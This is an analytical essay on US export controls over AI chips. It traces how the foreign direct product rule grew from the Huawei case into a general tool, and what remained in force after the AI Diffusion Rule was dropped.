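# How failed AI compute controls can leave extraterritorial law in force

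## What does it mean for a legal tool to outlast the scheme it was built for?

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs artificial intelligence (AI) models. Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. A compute scheme is a government programme that controls who may buy or rent these chips, which gives the government some control over who can build advanced AI. The United States has gone furthest with such schemes, mainly through export controls, which require sellers to get official permission before sending certain goods to certain places or buyers.

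Many of these rules are extraterritorial, meaning that one state uses them to regulate conduct, goods or people in another. For example, a Taiwanese factory may need US permission to ship a chip to a data centre in Malaysia. Such programmes come and go with governments, but their rules may remain wholly or partly in force. Foreign companies must then keep following rules made for a policy that nobody in office still defends.

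### Why governments control compute

AI developers combine data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy a published dataset or algorithm at almost no cost, but a chip is a physical object, and while one user occupies it no one else can. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases its case for governing compute on this difference. Large training runs are detectable because they need thousands of chips in big buildings that use a lot of power. Whoever holds a chip can exclude other people from it. Quantities are easy to state ("chips can be counted"), and very few firms make the chips.

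That last advantage has held up well. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of most advanced AI chips, had 72.5% of all contract chipmaking, including ordinary chips, in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Its nearest rival, Samsung, had 5.9%. Modern AI chips also require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns and are made only by the Dutch company ASML. Its target for 2026 is at least 60 machines, according to The Decoder's *The company with a monopoly on AI's most critical machine*. Nuclear export controls are harder to enforce because between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the goods they cover, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), while many steps in the chip supply chain have a single company. Ownership of AI compute is also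 concentrated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025.

Counting chips is easier in principle than in practice, though. The totals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* come from company accounts, analysts and press reports, and most of the 90% confidence intervals span roughly a factor of two. A government that can demand sales records could do better, but those records don't show what happens to the chips after the sale. Chip export controls rely on someone being able to check what buyers do with the chips, spot shipments passing through third countries, and stop barred customers from renting the same computing power over the internet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls themselves provide none of these abilities.

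The facts behind a scheme can also go out of date. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments should keep open the option of restraining AI development, and lists ways they could lose it, including smuggling and better algorithms. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. A threshold that made sense when officials chose it may therefore make little sense two years later, but it stays in the regulations until somebody amends it.

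### How an export licence works

*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, traces the chain of authority. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), Congress authorised the President to control exports and assigned most of the work of controlling them to the Commerce Department. Within that department, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which list controlled items and set the rules on who needs a licence for them.

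BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* starts with five facts: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do (financing a weapons project, for instance). The exporter then determines whether the item is "subject to the EAR", meaning that BIS claims authority over it. If it isn't, the exporter has no obligations to BIS. If it is, the exporter finds the item's entry on the control list and looks up the destination in a table of countries. A cross in the relevant cell means that the sale needs a licence, unless a written exception covers it. The buyer's identity can also trigger a licence requirement, as it does for foreign parties named on the Entity List. The chip rules rely heavily on Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

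Goods can therefore fall under US jurisdiction without needing a licence. An ordinary American toaster, for example, is subject to the EAR but can be exported almost anywhere without one. Jurisdiction is arguably harder to acquire than a licence requirement is to impose, at least over foreign goods, because other governments object to it. Once BIS has claimed jurisdiction over a class of goods, it can require licences for another country by amending a table. A government that withdraws its licence requirements but keeps its jurisdiction can therefore reimpose them later.

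### Three kinds of law that cross borders

Few people dispute a state's right to control what leaves its own ports, but the United States also claims jurisdiction over some goods made in other countries. *The Extraterritorial Reach of US Export Control Law* (Voetelink, 2023) distinguishes two grounds for this claim. One is that the foreign product contains controlled American parts above a minimum share set by the EAR. The other is the foreign direct product rule (FDPR), which can cover a product with no American content if its maker used certain US technology, software or equipment. Two foreign companies can trade such an item "without ever touching US territory" and still need a US licence. The destination scope of an FDPR sets where an item must be going for the rule to apply. Voetelink holds that international law permits rules of this kind only where the regulating state has a genuine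 link to what it regulates. Voetelink thinks national security can in principle provide that link, but that the United States ought to justify its use of the power better.

Secondary sanctions apply to dealings instead of goods. A primary sanction binds the sanctioning state's own citizens and companies. A secondary sanction threatens foreigners who deal with the target, and the law firm Steptoe notes that the United States can carry out this threat "even where no U.S. nexus exists". Banks are the most affected. Cleary Trade Watch (2026) explains that the US Treasury can restrict a foreign bank's correspondent accounts, the accounts at American banks through which it moves dollars, if the bank knowingly handles a significant transaction for certain sanctioned Iranian parties. The bank then has to choose between its Iranian customers and the American financial system, and most international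 banks would have to give up the Iranian customers.

States can respond to another country's extraterritorial rules with blocking laws, which forbid their own companies to comply or let those companies recover the losses the rules cause. The European Union adopted its blocking statute in 1996 in response to US measures on Cuba, Iran and Libya. The European Commission's *What is the blocking statute?* states, without Voetelink's qualifications, that the EU does not recognise the extraterritorial application of other countries' laws and considers it contrary to international law. The statute applies to foreign laws listed in an annex, so the EU has its own text to update whenever one of those laws ceases to exist.

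### The layers of a scheme

Asking whether a compute scheme is over raises several questions, because a scheme has several layers and different people control each one.

| Layer | What it consists of | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Political aim | The purpose that leaders have in mind, such as keeping AI chips from a rival's army | The government of the day, by changing its mind |
| Programme | The named policy, with its staff, budget and diplomacy | Ministers, by announcement |
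| Regulatory text | The rules in force, such as the EAR | The agency, by issuing another rule |
| Statutory authority | The act that empowers the agency, such as ECRA | The legislature |
| Agency practice | Licensing decisions, guidance, investigations | Senior officials, by instructing staff |
| Company compliance | Contract clauses, customer checks, refused orders | Each company for itself |
| Other states' counter-laws | Blocking laws and similar measures | Foreign governments and legislatures |

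Suppose that a country called Norland adopts a Safe Chips Programme. Anyone in the world who wants more than a thousand advanced chips must get a Norlandic licence, even for chips made in a foreign factory, if the factory used Norlandic design software. Neighbouring Sudria objects and forbids its companies to comply. Two years later Norland elects a government that thinks the programme was a mistake. The new minister closes the programme office and tells the inspectors to drop their cases, and newspapers report that the programme is over. But the government has not repealed the regulation, because repeal takes months of drafting and the minister has other priorities. The act behind it is also unchanged. A Sudrian distributor still refuses large orders from customers without a Norlandic licence, because its bank insists on compliance with Norlandic export law and a later minister might prosecute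 today's sales. By refusing, the distributor breaks Sudria's law, which still lists the Norlandic regulation among those that companies must not obey.

Something close to the Norlandic half of this story has happened in the United States. In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips, and in May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it had told staff not to enforce it. A year later, GAO found that the rule "remains legally in effect". The law firm Pillsbury says companies have to make risk-based decisions about compliance.

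### Failure, and what comes after it

A scheme can fail in several overlapping ways. A successor government can drop it, or officials can adopt it and never enforce it. If it rests on an agreement, a party can withdraw. It can also run as designed and still not work, for example because smugglers supply the barred buyer or because better algorithms let that buyer manage with chips the rules allow.

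The AI Diffusion Rule failed in two of these ways, since a new administration dropped it and, two days before companies had to start complying, announced that it would not enforce it. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran failed because one party, the United States, abandoned it in 2018. Brocza observes in *The EU Legal Protection System against the Effects of Extra-territorial Application* that Washington had never lifted its primary sanctions under that agreement, and that it reinstated all the secondary sanctions connected with Iran's nuclear programme.

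How a scheme fails probably affects what happens to the law behind it, although this is conjecture until the cases bear it out. A minister who has denounced a predecessor's scheme has a reason to repeal it, while one whose own scheme is being evaded is more likely to tighten it. A promise not to enforce a rule may keep it on the books longer than strict enforcement would, because it removes companies' main reason to lobby for repeal.

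After its scheme fails, a rule can persist, ratchet or revive. It persists if it stays in force. It ratchets if the legal reach that remains is wider than it was before the scheme. It revives if officials reuse it after it has lain idle. In Norland the regulation persisted. If the minister later repeals most of it but keeps the clause on foreign-made chips, over which Norland had never claimed authority before Safe Chips, the rule has ratcheted. If the clause then goes unused for five years until another minister uses it to stop a sale, it has revived.

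How easily a rule can be revived depends a good deal on how the government ended it. A suspension, or stay, stops the rule from applying for a time but leaves its text in place, so a short notice or the passing of a date can bring it back. Rescission removes the text, so to restore the rule the agency must write and issue it again. The statute behind the rule usually survives both. An instruction to staff not to enforce the rule is weaker than either, because the duty to obtain a licence continues and only the risk of punishment falls.

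### Four tests

Four questions help to tell these outcomes apart.

1. What text remained? The answer has to come from the regulations in force, because an announcement of repeal can precede the repeal by a long way (eighteen months, for the AI Diffusion Rule).
2. Is its reach wider than before the scheme? The right baseline is the day before the scheme began. Beside the scheme at its height, almost any remnant looks small.
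3. Did officials reuse it? A rule that nobody enforces may still deter companies, but deterrence leaves fainter traces than a refused licence or a prosecution.
4. Would the government probably have adopted it anyway?

The fourth is the hardest, and without it the other three can mislead. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes US chip controls as expanding progressively since October 2022, "albeit in fits and starts". Given that trend, a wide rule in 2026 might be left over from a failed scheme, or it might be the next step BIS would have taken anyway. Evidence that could help distinguish the two, though not with certainty, includes whether officials had proposed the same rule before the scheme existed, what reasons they gave for keeping it, and whether legislators were pressing for it independently.

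Direct evidence is scarce because only one worldwide compute licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, has ever gone from adoption to repeal. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS rescinded most of it on 19 November 2026 but kept one licence exception and the worldwide destination scope of the FDPR for advanced computing. The rescission was part of a broader rule on remote access to "super intelligence (SI)" chips (BIS, 2026). US regulations of late 2026 use "super intelligence" to mean AI.

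The US export rules on the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei, the Iran sanctions and the European blocking statute are analogies for compute licensing, but they differ from it in important ways. The Huawei rules began as a measure against one company and its subsidiaries, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule covered most of the world. The Iran sanctions get their force from the dollar, and the agreement that suspended some of them had several parties, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule was one government's regulation of a product that very few firms can make. Companies also had years to adapt to sanctions that the Treasury was enforcing. The AI Diffusion Rule was never enforced, so its history provides no direct evidence of how companies behave when a compute scheme they have organised their business around ends.

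## How did a rule aimed at Huawei become a general tool?

The first foreign direct product rule dates from May 1959. It covered sensitive goods bound for US adversaries in the Cold War, and officials seldom applied it over the next sixty years. In 2020 BIS wrote a version for a single customer, Huawei, that covered nearly anything a factory had made with common chip-industry equipment. By December 2024 BIS had issued eight more, directed at Russia, Belarus, Iran and China's chip and supercomputer industries. Some repeat parts of the Huawei text word for word.

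### How the rule works

The *de minimis* rule sets the share of American content that makes a foreign product subject to the EAR. According to BIS's *Part 734*, controlled US content must exceed 25% of the product's value, or 10% if the product is going to an embargoed country such as Iran or North Korea. Suppose a German company builds a €1,000 instrument with €200 of American parts that need a licence for both India and Iran. The American share is 20%, so the instrument is subject to the EAR if it is going to Iran but not if it is going to India. The company can avoid US jurisdiction by buying fewer American parts. For a few categories the threshold is zero, so a single American military component of certain types brings a foreign product under the EAR if the buyer is in an arms-embargoed country.

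The FDPR has no such threshold. What matters is how the maker produced the item and where the item is going.

An item can pass the product test in two ways. First, it may be the direct product of listed technology or software, meaning the immediate result of using it. A chip layout made with American design software, for example, is a direct product of that software. Second, it may come from a foreign plant when the plant, or a "major component" of it, is itself the direct product of listed technology or software. A major component is any equipment essential to production, and BIS treats every machine used at any stage as essential, including those that test finished chips. The machine need not come from the United States. *US Government Hurls Another Export Control Grenade at Huawei*, a May 2020 alert from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, gives the example of a Taiwanese factory with Chinese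 recrystallising equipment whose maker had used US technology. *Out of Control*, a 2026 law journal article by Teter, compares the effect to contamination.

Most versions of the rule apply only to items on the US control list. The Huawei version has no such restriction, so, as Teter points out, it can apply to a Sony PlayStation or a five-year-old laptop.

The rule covers an item that passes the product test only if it also passes a destination or end-user test. Some versions name countries, while others apply to customers whose entries on the Entity List carry a particular footnote. Most require "knowledge" that the item is going to such a country or customer. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that this is highly probable, which BIS can infer when a company has ignored facts it knew.

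Passing both tests establishes only jurisdiction. The licence requirement comes from the Entity List for Huawei and from a separate set of national and regional security controls for AI chips.

### One foundry on four dates

Suppose a foundry in Taiwan, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, produces four types of chip. The chips contain no American parts, but one machine on the production line is the direct product of listed US technology. None of the four was on the control list for national security reasons before October 2022. The table shows how US jurisdiction applies to each one.

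| Chip and customer | 2019 | After May 2020 | After August 2020 | After October 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone chip that Huawei designed, for Huawei | Outside | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Standard catalogue chip, for Huawei | Outside | Outside | Inside | Inside |
| AI chip for a data centre, for a Chinese company on no US list | Outside | Outside | Outside | Inside |
| Ordinary phone chip, for a Chinese company on no US list | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |

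BIS added Huawei and 68 affiliates to the Entity List in May 2019, and 46 more in August. Nobody could then send them anything subject to the EAR without a licence. But the foundry's chips were not subject to the EAR, because they had no American content and the 1959 rule applied only to goods the United States controlled for national security reasons. So an American manufacturer needed a licence to sell Huawei a chip that a Taiwanese rival could sell freely.

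BIS closed part of this gap on 15 May 2020. Its new rule (Federal Register, 2020) attached a footnote ("footnote 1") to the Huawei entries on the Entity List. A foreign-made item bound for a company with the footnote became subject to the EAR if its maker had used listed US technology, software or equipment and the item came from Huawei's own design or technology. BIS presented this as a use of its existing authority under ECRA, so it needed no action from Congress. The phone chip that Huawei had designed met both conditions, but the catalogue chip did not, and ArentFox Schiff told its clients that the rule "could have been a whole lot worse for US engineering". Chips already in production on 15 May could still go to Huawei until mid-September.

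BIS dropped the design condition after three months, partly in response to comments it described in *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020). Some commenters had pointed out that Huawei could still buy comparable foreign chips, which in BIS's view put sellers under US jurisdiction at a disadvantage. Others had complained that nobody could tell whose design a chip was, since several firms usually contribute to it. The rule that replaced the condition on 17 August 2020 was much wider. It required only that the item would go into something Huawei made, bought or ordered, or that Huawei was a party to the sale.

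A trade association asked BIS to exempt older chips, such as those made on 28-, 65- and 130-nanometre processes, which it considered much less important for security. BIS refused, saying the government needed to review every transaction. It agreed only to consider licence applications case by case, rather than normally refusing them, where the item could support telecommunications only below the 5G level.

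BIS said it wanted to treat American and foreign goods comparably, but its rule for foreign goods goes slightly further, as the law firm Akin Gump noted in *US Government Clarifies, Reorganizes and Renames Descriptions of How Foreign-Produced Items Outside* (2022). An American chip needs a licence only if the listed company is the purchaser, the end user or one of two kinds of consignee. The Huawei rule lists these four roles only as examples, so another connection with the sale may be enough, and BIS has not defined which connections count.

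In October 2022 BIS introduced an advanced computing rule that applied to powerful AI chips bound for China, even if the buyer was on no list. Ordinary phone chips for unlisted companies remained outside the controls, as they would have in 2019.

### From one footnote to a section of its own

Before 2022 the FDPR text was split between two parts of the EAR. On 3 February 2022 BIS moved it into a single section, § 734.9, and named each of the four existing rules. Two of these were recent but uncontroversial. In 2013 and 2014 the government had moved many military and satellite items from the State Department's arms export rules to the EAR, and BIS wrote FDPRs for them. According to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule* (2022), these FDPRs largely reproduced restrictions the State Department already had.

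In *Foreign-Direct Product Rules* (2022), BIS reorganised the rules and extended the definition of "major component" to all four of them, including those for satellites and military parts. It said that the reorganisation made no substantive change, which is true of most of it. The older rules had used the phrase since 1964 without defining it. BIS first defined it for the Huawei rule in May 2020, and explained that August that any equipment involved in any stage of production counts. After the 2022 change, Akin Gump advised companies that had used a narrower definition of their own to reconsider which of their products were subject to the EAR.

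Akin Gump also thought that the new arrangement "sets the stage for easier extensions" in a client alert dated 9 February 2022, when the Biden administration was openly considering export controls on Russia. Extensions are easier partly because each rule in § 734.9 has its own lettered paragraph, with the product scope first and the countries or end users after it, so officials can add another rule in the same form. The Huawei rule is even easier to extend. Its text refers to companies with footnote 1 and never mentions Huawei, so BIS could apply it to any company on the Entity List by attaching the footnote. BIS amended § 734.9 twelve times between its creation and the end of 2024, though some amendments may have been corrections.

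The table lists the versions up to December 2024. The letters are the paragraphs of § 734.9 that contained them in April 2026.

| Date | Rule | Trigger | Items | Destination or end user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1959 | National security (b) | Cold War | Items controlled for national security reasons | Countries of national security concern or under embargo |
| October 2013 | "600 series" (d) | Transfer of military items to the EAR | Listed military items | Several country groups, including D:5 |
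| November 2014 | Satellites and spacecraft (c) | Transfer of space items to the EAR | Listed space items | D:5 and embargoed countries |
| May and August 2020 | Footnote 1 (e)(1) | Huawei's purchases of foreign-made chips | Any | Huawei and its listed affiliates |
| February 2022 | Russia and Belarus (f) | Invasion of Ukraine | Items on the control list, later also other goods | Russia, then Belarus and occupied Crimea |
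| February 2022 | Military end users (g) | Invasion of Ukraine | Any | Companies with footnote 3 |
| October 2022 | Advanced computing (h) | China's military use of AI | Advanced chips and computers | China at first |
| October 2022 | Supercomputers (i) | China's military use of supercomputers | Any | Supercomputers in China |
| October 2022 | Footnote 4 (e)(2) | China's military use of AI and supercomputers | Any | Chinese entities with footnote 4 |
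| February 2023 | Iran (j) | Iranian drones in Ukraine | Many listed items and drone parts | Iran |
| December 2024 | Chipmaking equipment (k) | China's chip industry | Certain advanced machines | Macau and D:5 |
| December 2024 | Footnote 5 (e)(3) | China's chip industry | A longer list of machines | Chip plants with footnote 5 |

The Russia rules arrived three weeks after the reorganisation. BIS published a fact sheet on them less than 24 hours after Russian forces crossed into Ukraine, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute. BIS's *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022) contained two rules, one for the whole country and one for military end users. CNAS (2022), a Washington think tank, called the country rule "the Huawei rule on steroids" and the military rule even stronger. The comparison is fair for inputs. The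 Huawei rule then listed 16 categories of technology and software, all in electronics, computing and telecommunications, while the Russia rules count technology and software from every category on the control list. Like the Huawei rule, the military rule also covers goods that are not on the control list. It first applied to 51 listed entities.

BIS targeted China again in its October 2022 rules. Besides controlling advanced chips by destination, it marked 28 Chinese entities with footnote 4 and applied to them what the Export Compliance Training Institute calls the "playbook initially constructed for Huawei". In the April 2026 EAR, the Huawei rule and the footnote 4 rule have the same end-user provisions except for the footnote number. The footnote 4 rule also uses the same list of technology and software, plus two encryption categories.

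In October 2023 BIS extended the reach of the advanced computing rule beyond China to most other countries that the EAR groups together for national security, missile or arms-embargo reasons. BIS made the rule worldwide in January 2025.

The version for Iran came in February 2023, after Russia had used Iranian drones against Ukraine. Its legal basis now differs from the others' because a 2024 act of Congress itself made certain foreign-produced items subject to the EAR when they are going to Iran. BIS can't withdraw that provision by itself. *Iran Foreign Direct Product Rule*, the notice in which BIS brought its own text into line with the act, records that the sponsors wanted to keep US technology out of weapons, including drones, that threaten American troops or key allies.

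The two rules of December 2024 apply to chipmaking machines, and they added a new way to meet the product test. A foreign machine now meets it if the machine *contains* a chip from a plant that uses listed equipment. Modern chipmaking machines are full of electronics, and few chip plants anywhere do without American equipment, so this condition probably covers most machines of these types, wherever their makers are. BIS similarly changed the de minimis rule, so that the usual 25% threshold does not apply to a specified machine bound for China if it contains even one US-origin chip of a listed kind.

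### What the rule did to Huawei

The FDPR severely damaged Huawei's business. TSMC, which made Huawei's best chips, stopped taking its orders in May 2020 and ended deliveries that September. Without a supply of chips, Huawei sold its cheaper phone brand, Honor, in November. Its reported revenue fell 29%, from 891 billion yuan in 2020 to 637 billion in 2021, and the revenue of its consumer business, which was mostly phones, halved from 483 billion to 243 billion. The Entity List had already hurt sales outside China by depriving new Huawei phones of Google's apps in 2019, but Huawei lost much of its phone business because it could not get chips.

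Other suppliers also had to comply. In April 2023 BIS fined the hard drive maker Seagate $300 million for selling Huawei more than seven million drives without a licence after August 2020. The drives were ordinary goods that Seagate could have sent almost anywhere else. They fell under the rule because the machines that made them were the direct product of listed US technology. Seagate's two competitors had stopped supplying Huawei when the rule changed.

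Huawei's recovery took about three years. In August 2023 it launched the Mate 60 Pro, and TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart, found that SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, had made the phone's 7-nanometre processor. TSMC, Huawei's old supplier, had begun mass-producing 7-nanometre chips in 2018, so Huawei was about five years behind, but it had an advanced phone chip again. Its 2024 revenue was 862 billion yuan, 97% of the 2020 figure, although this included businesses that were tiny in 2020, such as car technology.

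Huawei recovered because the rule is hard to enforce, not because of a gap in its wording. SMIC's factories use American equipment, so the rule very probably covers the chips SMIC makes for Huawei. But Huawei and SMIC are already on the Entity List, so they have much less to lose by breaking the rule than a Taiwanese company with American suppliers and customers.

The rule has another limit, because its end-user test depends on what the manufacturer knows. An intermediary who conceals the real customer can defeat the test, at least for a time. In October 2024 TechInsights found a die made by TSMC inside Huawei's AI processor, the Ascend 910B. TSMC had apparently made it for Sophgo, a Chinese design company that was not on the Entity List. BIS added Sophgo to the list in January 2025. That June, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could produce at most 200,000 AI chips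 in 2025. If that was right, the controls were still limiting Huawei's AI chip output, although Kessler was assessing his own agency's policy.

BIS did not narrow the rule in response. The list of technology and software behind footnote 1 has grown from 16 categories to 24. Some of the new categories may be old ones split up, but BIS has removed nothing from the list. The Entity List had 153 Huawei entities in August 2020, and Teter still counts more than 150 in 2026. BIS also became stricter about licences, and in May 2024 it revoked some that had allowed American companies to sell laptop and phone chips to Huawei. The main relaxations, for cybersecurity research and work on technical standards, date from 2020, before the recovery.

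### Applying the four tests

Until May 2020, no foreign direct product rule (FDPR) applied to named companies, and every version had a condition about the item itself. All of the Huawei text remains, and its reach is far wider than before the scheme. Officials have also reused the rule repeatedly, including in the Seagate penalty and in footnotes 3 and 4 to the Entity List.

By the definitions in the previous section, this looks like a ratchet, but it is not a clear case of law outlasting its scheme, because no government has abandoned the scheme. The attempt to deprive Huawei of advanced chips succeeded for about three years and has partly failed since. Two administrations, one from each party, have kept the rule in force and tightened it. Teter observes that nothing prevents the second Trump administration from narrowing the rule, but so far its officials have evidently not wanted to.

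The 1959 rule is a better example, and about as close to a revival as the history of the FDPR comes. It still applies to items made with technology for which an exporter would once have had to obtain a written assurance from the foreign recipient. Akin Gump describes this structure as a holdover from the Cold War, and reports that practitioners disagree about what it means for goods made in countries, such as Canada, to which the technology can now go without a licence. BIS told a commenter in 2020 that it was reviewing the issue, but the condition was still in the EAR in April 2026. The rule stayed in force, mostly unused, and in 2020 BIS applied its central idea, that a state can control foreign products made with its technology, to ordinary commerce.

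### Precedent or threat?

The fourth test, whether the government would have done the same anyway, applies to the eight later versions. The Huawei rule may have made each one easier to adopt. Alternatively, each may have responded to a new threat that BIS would have found some way to meet without the precedent.

Much of the evidence that the Huawei rule served as a precedent is in the wording of later rules. BIS copied nearly all of the footnote 4 rule from footnote 1, and the military end-user rule uses the same wording about items that a listed company has "produced, purchased, or ordered". The decisive change in 2020 was dropping any condition about the item, and both later rules omit it too. BIS also worked very fast in February 2022, which would have been hard if its drafters had started from scratch.

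But BIS had added versions of the foreign direct product rule in 2013 and 2014, before the Huawei rule existed. The later rules also fit what prompted them fairly closely. Iran's includes drone parts, and the supercomputer rule applies only to machines in China. If officials had simply copied the Huawei rule, the versions should all be about as broad as it is. They are not, because the rules for whole countries, such as Russia and Iran, generally require the item to be on a list, and so do both chipmaking rules of 2024, including the one that works through a footnote. Legislators also pressed for the Iran rule themselves, which is the kind of independent evidence the fourth test calls for.

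Russia is the most useful case for separating the two explanations, because other governments faced the same threat without having a Huawei rule to build on. Many US allies imposed similar controls on Russia within weeks, so it seems safe to conclude that the invasion would have led to severe US export controls even without the Huawei rule. But the allies generally did not claim jurisdiction over goods that foreigners made abroad with allied technology. The US did make such a claim, and that probably owes something to 2020, when BIS learned that a company as large as TSMC would give up a major customer to comply.

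The threats mostly explain when BIS acted and against whom, and the precedent explains much of the form its rules took. The two readings conflict only if the precedent led BIS to use the FDPR where a narrower control would have been enough. The footnote 4 rule is the most likely case. BIS could have limited it to chips and computers, as it did with the advanced computing rule issued the same day, but it reused the Huawei text, which doesn't limit the items covered. Teter counts nearly 100 listed entities with alleged ties to China's AI industry, up from 28 in October 2022.

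### Exemptions for allies

From 2022 on, BIS added exemptions for friendly governments, which the Huawei rule had lacked. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced that the Russia rules would not burden partner countries that had committed to "substantially similar" measures. In December 2024 BIS did much the same for chipmaking machines, exempting exports from a list of countries that included Japan and the Netherlands, where the main foreign manufacturers are based. South Korea and Taiwan were not on the list.

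Both exemptions remove the licence requirement but leave US jurisdiction in place. The paragraphs of § 734.9 that define that jurisdiction make no exception for partner countries, and other sections set out the licence requirements and exclusions. A Dutch machine bound for China can therefore be subject to the EAR even though its seller needs no American licence. If the Netherlands relaxed its own controls, BIS could end the exemption without first having to bring the machine under US jurisdiction.

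One provision goes further and gives up some US jurisdiction once an ally adopts its own control. Certain lithography machines have no de minimis threshold when the buyer will use them to make advanced chips, unless the country that first exported the machine has put it on its own control list. Japan did so in July 2023 and the Netherlands in September 2024, according to a footnote in BIS's text, so the ordinary threshold now applies to their exporters. The controls now also rest on Japanese and Dutch law, which a later US government could not repeal even if it abandoned the whole policy.

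## What survived the collapse of the AI Diffusion Rule?

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the broadest controls on AI compute that any government has written. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required a US licence to send the most powerful AI chips to any other country, and it put trained AI models under export control for the first time. The Trump administration dropped the rule, but the formal repeal in November 2026 left in place its claim of worldwide jurisdiction over foreign-made chips.

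### What the rule would have done

BIS measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, does 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,824.

The rule divided the world into three groups, which commentators called tiers. The top tier was the United States and 18 close partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. Companies based there could receive chips without a licence under a new exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA). The bottom tier was Country Group D:5 and Macau, where BIS would normally refuse a licence. The middle tier was everyone else, more than 120 countries according to the investment newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR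 74970)* (Gayed, 2026).

Buyers in the middle tier could get a limited number of advanced chips. Another new exception, Low Processing Performance (LPP), let each buyer receive 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Larger orders counted towards a national quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Companies that met security standards could apply for a special status that exempted them from the quota. Those from the top tier could then build data centres nearly anywhere, as long as they kept no more than a quarter of their AI compute outside the top tier and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. Companies from the middle tier could get up to 320,000 advanced chips per country by the end of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* explains that BIS set these allocations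 one chip generation behind what it thought a developer would need to train the most advanced models.

BIS controlled model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, through a new control list entry, ECCN 4E091. It covered the weights of closed models, those whose developers have not published them, if training had taken more than 10^26 operations (Perkins Coie, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, 2025).

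The AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement needed worldwide jurisdiction. Since October 2023, the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) for advanced computing had applied only to chips going to certain groups of countries, or to companies with a parent in Country Group D:5 or Macau, wherever those companies were. It did not cover a chip made in Taiwan for a Brazilian buyer, for example. BIS therefore extended the destination scope in § 734.9(h) of the EAR to every country and added a separate FDPR, § 734.9(l), for foreign-produced model weights.

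### Who objected, and to what

Until 2025 the chip controls concentrated on China and on countries through which BIS thought chips might reach it. Chinese companies could still buy chips through intermediaries in other countries or rent computers there. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes the rule's purpose as limiting adversaries' access to what they need to train advanced systems, and keeping most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries. The rule controlled model weights for the same reason, because anyone who copies a trained model gets the result of the training without needing the chips to do it. In the notice published with the rule, BIS (2025) used the phrase "secure ecosystems for the responsible diffusion and use of AI".

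Nvidia called the rule misguided, and Oracle, which runs data centres in many countries, argued that it would hand foreign customers to Chinese suppliers. The European Commission publicly objected that BIS had put ten EU members in the top tier and the other seventeen in the middle, although they form a single market. When the new administration dropped the rule, BIS echoed the companies' and the Commission's complaints, calling it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" (quoted by Jenner & Block) and saying it would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status.

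These complaints were mainly about caps, tiers and paperwork. A cap can lose a company a sale, but jurisdiction alone has little effect on it until BIS attaches a licence requirement. That may be why the worldwide FDPR scope could outlast such an unpopular rule. Removing the caps met most of the objections and left few companies with a reason to keep lobbying about the rest.

### What BIS issued on the day it dropped the rule

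BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and promised a simpler replacement. The same day it issued three guidance documents that took "narrower aim at China's access", according to the risk-analysis company Kharon.

One BIS guidance document concerned Huawei's Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. BIS reasoned that Huawei had probably designed the chips with American software, or that a factory had made them on equipment derived from American technology, so they were subject to the EAR. Since nobody had obtained the required licences, the chips had probably been produced in violation of the EAR. General Prohibition Ten bars anyone from buying, using, financing or servicing an item while knowing that a violation has occurred in connection with it. A Malaysian company that bought Ascend chips from Huawei in Malaysia could therefore break US law, even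 if no American took part. BIS at first stated in its press release that using the chips "anywhere in the world" was a violation. It soon removed those words, but the guidance kept its legal argument.

The Commerce Department gave up licensing chip sales between friendly countries and, on the same day, claimed authority over the use of Chinese chips in those countries. It didn't need the Diffusion Rule to do so, because the Huawei rule and the 2022 foreign direct product rule for advanced computing already gave it jurisdiction.

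The other two documents gave advice on spotting diversion and warned about training AI models for Chinese parties. BIS said a company supplying chips might need a licence if it knew that a data centre abroad would use them to train models for a Chinese company for military-intelligence or weapons uses. This was an early, much narrower version of the remote-access rule of 2026.

### Eighteen months in the regulations

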